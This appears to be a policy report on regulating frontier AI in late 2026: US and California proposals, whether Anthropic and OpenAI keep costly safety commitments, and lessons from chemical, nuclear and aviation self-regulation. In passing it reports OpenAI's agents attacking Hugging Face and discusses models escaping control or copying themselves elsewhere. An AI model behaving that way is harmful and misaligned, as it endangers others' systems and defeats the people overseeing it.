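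Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats will then have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If they all backed a bill, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 11 to override a veto from Trump, who has called the claim that AI will destroy the world a hoax. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but 67 would be hard to get without weakening the rules. Narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, may have a better chance.

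### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban companies from building "artificial superintelligence". A summary defines this as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, developers of other advanced AI would have to suspend work until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The government could break up companies that violated the ban, and executives could spend decades in prison. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

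The argument for a ban is that no test or inspector can make a system safe if humans cannot control it. A ban also does not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable. The penalties are large enough to outweigh the gain from a breach, because an executive who might go to prison for decades cannot treat the risk as a business expense.

The hardest part of a ban is defining what it covers. Models already beat most people at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how many abilities a system needs before it matches a human in general. If the threshold is too low, the ban could cover systems that people already use, and if it is too high, officials might act only after a company had built what the ban was meant to prevent. Officials would also have to know what unreleased models could do, because developers could otherwise cross the threshold in secret. A ban would therefore need more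 access than the other proposals.

Anthropic's proposals have become stricter, though they still fall well short of a ban. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a draft that the company shared with Congress would have let the government halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline that included compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, assessors embedded in every company, and government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the outline also suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Casar replied that only a ban would be enough,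 while Amodei considers stopping AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

### Weak agencies, leaks and abuse

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that requiring approval before release would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every model. Gottheimer's bill would let a company deploy its model if the government missed the review deadline, so an understaffed agency would delay models without checking them. If companies had to wait for an answer instead, the same staff shortage would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones.

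Reviewing major releases may still be manageable. If five developers each release a major model every 110 days, the agency would review about 17 models a year. At 30 days each, the reviews would take 510 days of work, which two teams could do in a year. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. Internal models are harder to review because engineers may change them every day. Evaluators who work at the company, as under SAFE AI, could follow those changes, but the government would need a team at each developer.

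The agency would also hold secrets worth stealing. A file describing the weaknesses of every leading model would be valuable to a hostile government, and a company's rivals could learn from its research plans. Inspectors can reduce this risk by examining sensitive material on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions. The FRONTIER Act would require a secure system for reports and a process for protecting trade secrets. Secrets are not necessarily safe with companies either. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American developers, which would give China better access to the weights than the US government has.

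Officials could also use the power to stop a model against a company they dislike. Anthropic's draft guards against this by requiring a judge's approval first, but a model that is attacking other computers can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their case. The panel advising Newsom would let an order take effect immediately and have a court review it afterwards. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would need compelling evidence and would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger passed. This seems better for emergencies, because a court can end a wrongful shutdown, even if a few days of it can be costly, whereas it may not be possible to recall a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

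California could act sooner than Congress, because the governor and the legislature broadly agree and no president can veto the result. But the state's shutdown power is only a recommendation, and by default a law passed next year would not take effect until January 2028. Lawmakers could avoid most of the delay by passing it with a two-thirds majority or in a special session. Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law in court on grounds of free speech, due process and California's authority over business outside its borders. In December 2025 Trump also ordered federal agencies to look for ways to challenge state AI laws they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

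### Slower progress and rivals abroad

Critics of government control argue that it would delay the benefits of AI. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) objects to a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would require developers to submit models to the Energy Department before deployment and allow the government to nationalise the technology if it found the danger too great. Investors have less reason to fund a better model if the state may take it away. Even a mild rule does some harm, since a 30-day review of a model that would help doctors save lives leaves them without it for that time.

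This objection is strongest against nationalisation or an open-ended approval process. A fixed 30-day review delays each release by a month, but the developer can work on its next model in the meantime, so progress need not slow down by much. Rules on internal use that make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before a new model can help with research slow the research itself, because the developer must carry on with the old model. Amodei and the sponsors of SAFE AI want that effect because they think safety work needs time to catch up. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

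But American law cannot slow a Chinese developer. If American companies wait while others carry on, the most capable models may eventually belong to a government that imposes no comparable safeguards. This is one of Amodei's reasons for opposing a pause. Supporters of regulation can reply that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the models. Wiblin suggests that Congress could require companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models, and could tighten export controls on advanced chips. Those measures would help preserve the American lead, and companies could then use some of that time for testing.

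## Do AI companies keep commitments that cost them?

California can fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises and can rewrite it. Much therefore depends on whether companies keep their promises when doing so hurts their business. Defenders of self-regulation think companies will keep their word to protect their reputations, because customers, employees and investors remember broken promises. Critics expect companies to abandon their promises once a rival moves ahead. The best evidence comes from promises that hurt a company's business to keep, because a promise to do what the company would have done anyway doesn't test either view.

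### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights from theft and rewarding outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

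Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of them and settled the rest with their co-authors.

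The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (both 67%). Apple came last with 13%. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, so it may deserve some credit for their higher scores. But its members also build many of the most advanced models, which the commitments were mainly about.

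Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. Half of them made no such models and got most of these points automatically, but the other half averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none showed evidence of more than two of the three measures. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because the other five companies could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

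Every company described what its models could do, which also helps advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws.

Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security that hides the details from thieves gets the same zero as a company with no security. The scores therefore don't establish that companies kept the easy promises and neglected the demanding ones. The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

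The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after signing, what they did to meet each commitment. Such reports would have helped answer this question, but the signers of the 2026 White House Accord didn't agree to provide them either.

### The 2024 Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would decide what level of risk was intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model.

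It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework, and most of the largest American developers had done so by the Paris summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published theirs, while xAI had only a draft.

The promise to stop is much harder for outsiders to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and does most of the measuring. Even the company may not know whether it has crossed one. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it added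 the safeguards anyway in such cases.

### How the frameworks changed

A commitment to pause training was central to Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In its notes on the 2024 version, Anthropic reaffirmed its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

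On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with two lists. One contains what it plans to do whatever its competitors do. The other contains stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry, about which it writes: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It added three promises that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
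|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does so |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

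The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, where a delay would hurt it most.

Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It also says that governments have acted slowly and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

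Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had forced the company to fall behind anyone, and it concedes that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Heidy Khlaaf, a critic quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they’re open for business".

An earlier and much smaller change may worry critics more. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first put a stricter set of safeguards into effect, it also amended their security requirements to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could do this, and that would-be bioweapon makers were more likely to get help by tricking a model than by stealing one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic lowered the standard just when it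 had to start meeting it.

OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

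The public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the exception. The condition on overall risk is weaker because if five developers each decide that their own adjustment adds only a little risk, the total may still be large. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it is too loose about the level of assurance it requires.

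### Expensive pauses

The best recent evidence for the defenders comes from OpenAI. Its framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026, OpenAI thought a model called Astra might have reached this level for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It also suspended many research jobs involving Astra until they could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level.

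OpenAI appears to have done roughly what its rule required, even though this was against its commercial interest. It paused training and testing of its most capable models again that month, and later said this had hurt its competitive position, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). However, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so the company was under far more pressure than usual. It was also rewriting the framework at the time. OpenAI said the rewrite was part of a general tightening of its standards, but a company that can change its rules during a crisis could also loosen them under competitive pressure.

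Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, is a different kind of evidence because Anthropic had not promised it. In April, Anthropic had clarified in its policy that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise, but outsiders could not have counted on it, and Anthropic can end it when it likes.

### Grading the companies

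The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, grades AI developers about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public information and material from the companies. According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, Anthropic came first with a C+, and no company got an A in any category. The report called the industry's efforts against existential threats "entirely inadequate".

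Anthropic also led with a C+ a year earlier, as Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, gave it 35 out of 100 at the time, also the highest score. Anthropic's practices may have changed even though its grade stayed the same, since reviewers may expect more as models become more dangerous.

The grades measure safety practices in general, so a company could break a promise and still get a good grade if its other practices were good. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral, which came last, said the method did not suit how it develops models. It releases models that users can download and modify, so it has less control over them after release than OpenAI or Anthropic has over theirs.

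### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges".

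*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The center pointed in particular to the commitments to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February, and also accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had ranked Anthropic first in July. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) suggests that such different people could sign partly because the text is so vague.

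The word "quietly" doesn't fit the February decision, which Anthropic announced in a post explaining its reasons. It fits the change to the insider rule better, although Anthropic recorded that change in a public changelog. The charge about branding is more serious, because the argument from reputation assumes that people punish a company for breaking its word. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), experts told the Associated Press in September that calls for caution could help AI companies attract investors before they went public.

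Anthropic's share sale offers a rough test. The company had announced its change of policy, so in the earlier formula the chance of detection p was 1 and only the size of the penalty s was in doubt. Nine months later Anthropic raised about $81 billion in a record offering that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Any penalty from investors was evidently too small to prevent a record sale, and some investors may have preferred a company that was free to keep racing. Employees may care more. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned publicly in September and called for a pause.

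Anthropic has defended itself most clearly when answering earlier critics. After a researcher resigned that month and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin by listing decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including supporting SB 53, filtering biology questions very aggressively, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic made sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money or influence for safety, but weaker evidence that it will keep a particular promise, because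 most of the items were choices it made at the time rather than promises it had made earlier.

### Broken, revised and vague promises

Critics often accuse companies of breaking promises that the companies had revised or that were too vague to break. The distinction matters because the law treats broken, revised and vague promises differently.

A company breaks a promise when it fails to do what the promise requires while the promise is in force. Anthropic's first framework called for tests at least every three months, and in 2024 the company admitted finishing a round three days late, which was a breach, though a trivial one. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

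A company revises a promise when it changes the terms before it has failed to meet them. Anthropic did this in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

Some promises are too vague for anyone to identify a breach. Companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised to work on "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", but didn't specify how much progress would be enough. When Wang and colleagues assessed the companies, they gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict it.

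The FTC and California can act mainly against broken promises, so a company that fears legal trouble has a reason to revise its commitments before breaking them or to word them vaguely. Anyone who judges developers only by proven breaches would miss this incentive and would not count the end of Anthropic's pause commitment as a failure.

### Are conditional promises just as useful?

Anthropic's defenders can argue that a conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one that the company will eventually break, and at least as useful. They are right that it is more honest, because a company misleads people when it promises to stop but knows it would keep going if its rivals pulled ahead.

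How useful it is to promise to wait if a rival waits depends largely on what the rivals can see of each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers must each choose between waiting for safety work to catch up and racing ahead. Each gets 4 if both wait and 2 if both race. If only one waits, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each prefers to wait if the other does, so both can sincerely make that promise.

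But if neither developer can see what the other is doing, the promises may not be enough. Let q be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival waiting. The developer gets 4q on average by waiting and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q by racing, so it should wait only if q is above two-thirds. Now suppose that there are five rivals, that one racer is enough to remove the benefit of waiting, and that the developer is 90% sure of each rival independently. The chance that all five wait is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This is below two-thirds, so the developer races even though it would prefer that everyone waited.

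Anthropic's real conditions have the same difficulty. It needs "strong evidence" about all relevant competitors before it promises to match their safeguards, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. Because Anthropic makes that judgement itself, outsiders would also struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

An unconditional promise that rivals believed would work better in this example. A developer that is sure its competitor will wait gets 4 by waiting and only 3 by racing, so it waits too. If racing against a developer that waits were worth 5, the same promise would give the rival a lead. Anthropic fears this second situation. Its public calls for industry-wide rules fit both situations, because in each, every developer does better if all of them wait than if all of them race.

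An unconditional promise can also be useful long before any company has to pause. Anthropic says its old framework led it to build better filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Mowshowitz argues that companies should respect their thresholds even when they think a particular case should be exempt, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons to make exceptions. He would let companies relax a rule when they have good evidence, but would require much stronger evidence when a release is pending.

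The defenders are right that conditional promises are more honest, but these promises are less useful when nobody can check the conditions. Companies could improve them by stating in advance what evidence would show that a condition applies, letting an outsider decide whether it does, and announcing every use of an exception, which OpenAI has promised to do.

They would also need a common way to measure progress. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits that a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. It wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements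 in reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores but calculated them on internal code, so rivals and the public cannot verify them.

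## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI companies have made formal safety promises only since 2023, and outsiders can measure very little of what those promises achieved. Older industries offer better evidence. Researchers have decades of data on the industry safety programmes that American chemical companies and nuclear power operators each set up after a famous accident. The chemical programme had no outside inspectors for more than ten years, while nuclear operators began inspecting one another within a few years.

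### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of people with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to adopt.

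The code listed more than 100 management practices but let companies choose their own targets. It required them to keep reducing waste, for instance, without specifying by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and nobody from outside had to check. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

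King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities of about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Around 130 of the companies followed the code in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Total pounds of emissions would have been a poor measure, because some chemicals are far more toxic than others. King and Lenox therefore divided the pounds of each chemical by its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that a company has to report to the government. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 2 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score

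2/1 + 5,000/5,000 = 3

They then estimated each facility's expected score for each year from its number of employees and its part of the industry. A facility that scored 260 when similar facilities scored 200 counted as dirty, even if a much larger one elsewhere scored 1,000. A company's overall result was the average for its facilities, with more weight on the larger ones.

Large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals were the most likely to be members, probably because they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members were also dirtier than non-members of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were dirtier than average, so the difference was not due only to companies that already belonged to the association when it adopted the code.

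Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, about a ninth of the normal variation in companies' improvement, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that test relies entirely on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so many members could probably point to impressive reductions, but non-members improved more after the code began. Their yearly reductions sped up by about 11 percentage points compared with 1987–1989, while members' sped up by less than 2. Some of this gap may reflect more honest reporting by members, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The code also covered matters that emissions data do not measure, such as preparing for accidents.

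Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Those that expected to struggle with pollution may have joined to get help, and would have lagged with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using facts about a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join. That pressure would bring Dow's Louisiana plant under the code without directly affecting pollution there. The method would fail if Dow also moved cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

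Their published results, from 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the code, and its pollution intensity by 15.1%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase in pollution was equal to nearly four years of average reductions. An earlier draft found no clear difference in most comparisons, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average. Both studies describe Responsible Care before 2002, when it began to require outside certification.

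### How a code can hide poor performers

King and Lenox suggest that a code can act as a "smoke screen". Without one, companies respond to public pressure in different ways, which helps outsiders tell which companies are serious.

Suppose ten companies come under pressure after an accident. Six invest in cleaner plants and four do nothing, so neighbours and investors know which ones to press. If all ten then adopt a code and display its logo, someone who knows only the logo would give each company a 60% chance of being careful. The four careless companies would look better than they are, and the six careful ones would get less credit for their investment, so they would have less reason to invest again.

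Membership can also help a company after an accident, because the company can tell a court that it was following accepted practice. Activists may turn their attention to companies without the logo, and those companies may then clean up faster. King and Lenox give this as one explanation for the progress of non-members.

Companies can use self-regulation as a smoke screen only while outsiders can't easily see how each company performs. Emissions data were public, but raw totals mostly reflect plant size, so King and Lenox had to match thousands of facilities to employment records before they could compare them fairly. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

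### Promises under the Clean Air Act

Companies can also promise to police themselves in return for lenient treatment. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA reduces or waives some penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to regulating themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines which of these promises led to better compliance between 1993 and 2003 at US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

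Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most need to change, were significantly less likely to follow through.

Threats and surveillance both put pressure on a company, but they affect different decisions, which explains why surveillance helped and threats did not. A threat gives a company a reason to make a promise, since that may make the threat go away, while surveillance gives it a reason to keep the promise. When regulators watch competitors as well, an honest company also has less reason to fear that a rival will save money by cheating.

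Suppose that 40 plants would sign a promise without any threat, and that 36 of them would keep it. A threat then persuades another 60 plants to sign, but none of them changes what it does. The share of signers that keep their promise falls from 90% to 36%, and the regulator can't tell the 60 new signers from the others on paper.

Short gave the Stanford Social Innovation Review a more psychological explanation. She said that coercion turns self-regulation from a question of honesty into a game of cat and mouse, and that voluntary rules need some people who want to do the right thing. Another possible explanation is that regulators mostly threaten companies they already distrust, some of which would have broken their promises even without the threat.

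These findings don't show that penalties are useless, because every facility in the study was subject to a law with real penalties, whether or not an official had mentioned them. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best-known success of self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

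The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other operators for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and analysis. INPO matched industry salaries, so its inspectors knew about as much as the people they inspected. It has since added continuous monitoring of plant data and now sends larger teams to weaker plants.

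INPO inspected every nuclear site and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the operators' chief executives in a private room and showed them all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 led to a shutdown. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the executives whose plants got a 1. Responsible Care also relied on peer pressure, but its members compared self-assessments instead of inspection results.

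The operators' mutual insurance company also charged less for plants with good grades, and a company that left INPO would probably have lost its cover. US law makes each operator contribute to the cost of a major accident at any operator's plant, and the commentator Reddy argues that INPO emerged partly because operators realised they might have to pay for another company's negligence.

If a member does not respond to criticism, INPO can take the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can go further and close them. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO does not publish its findings on individual plants, but if it learns that an operator has broken federal rules, it must make sure that the NRC finds out.

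INPO and the NRC together forced changes at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems, including workers asleep on the job. INPO warned the operator for more than two years, sending letters and more inspectors, but the operator did not do enough. The plant closed only when the NRC, the public regulator, ordered it to shut down in 1987. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the operator's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other operators took INPO more seriously after that.

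### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Reactors became safer. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that over 30 years the nuclear industry had greatly reduced automatic emergency shutdowns and had cut its rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of the 1980s level. INPO itself says in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that radiation doses and industrial accidents were still near record lows at the end of 2024. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and INPO is struggling to meet its goal of halving serious events from their 2021 level.

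INPO's contribution to the improvement is much harder to measure. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside the code, but every nuclear operator joined INPO, leaving no outsiders for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but their result depends on what they assumed would have happened without INPO.

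Commercial incentives explain part of the nuclear industry's safety record. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to independent companies that competed to sell electricity. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the sold reactors. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body, covered both groups, so its existence alone cannot explain the difference.

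A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Many safety measures therefore pay for themselves, and operators might have adopted some of them without INPO.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has at times accused both INPO and the NRC of not inspecting plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

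New companies may soon test the model. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, although several others said they might join one of its programmes. The NRC also plans to inspect power plants less often, and its chair has partly justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Newcomers that stay out of INPO could therefore face fewer government inspections because of a culture they do not share.

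### When the regulator relies on the company

Public regulators sometimes hand part of their work to the companies they regulate. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had badly underestimated the danger of a fall in house prices, the agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

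The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let company engineers approve parts of aircraft designs on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough specialists to check everything. In 2011, the Deepwater Horizon commission cited these engineers as an example of self-policing in an industry that depends on its reputation. Boeing had gained more control over the arrangement in 2009, when it began selecting the engineers itself and they began reporting to Boeing managers rather than directly to the FAA.

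Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software about four times as powerful as it first planned, but key FAA officials did not know this. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that several of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

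The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the plane's flight-control software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA then grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency.

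Delegation does not always fail. US airline travel became much safer over decades in which the FAA relied on company engineers. But in this case the FAA had the legal power to stop the plane and did not use it in time, because the people it relied on to spot problems worked for Boeing.

### Comparing the cases

The table marks each case on five conditions that might make self-regulation work. "Shared losses" means that one company's failure also harms the others, and a "regulator in reserve" is a public body that can step in when the industry's own enforcement fails.

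| Case | Measurable outcomes | Inspection | Sanctions | Shared losses | Regulator in reserve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Yes, for emissions | No | Not used | Reputation only | Not for the code | No better than non-members, perhaps worse |
| Clean Air Act promises | Yes | Varied | Yes | No | Yes | Kept more often under close surveillance |
| INPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large safety gains, perhaps partly from other causes |
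| Boeing 737 MAX | Mostly after accidents | Largely by Boeing staff | Yes, but late | Little | Yes, but poorly informed | Two fatal crashes |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Few | Starting | Weak | Reputation only | Partial | Too early to judge |

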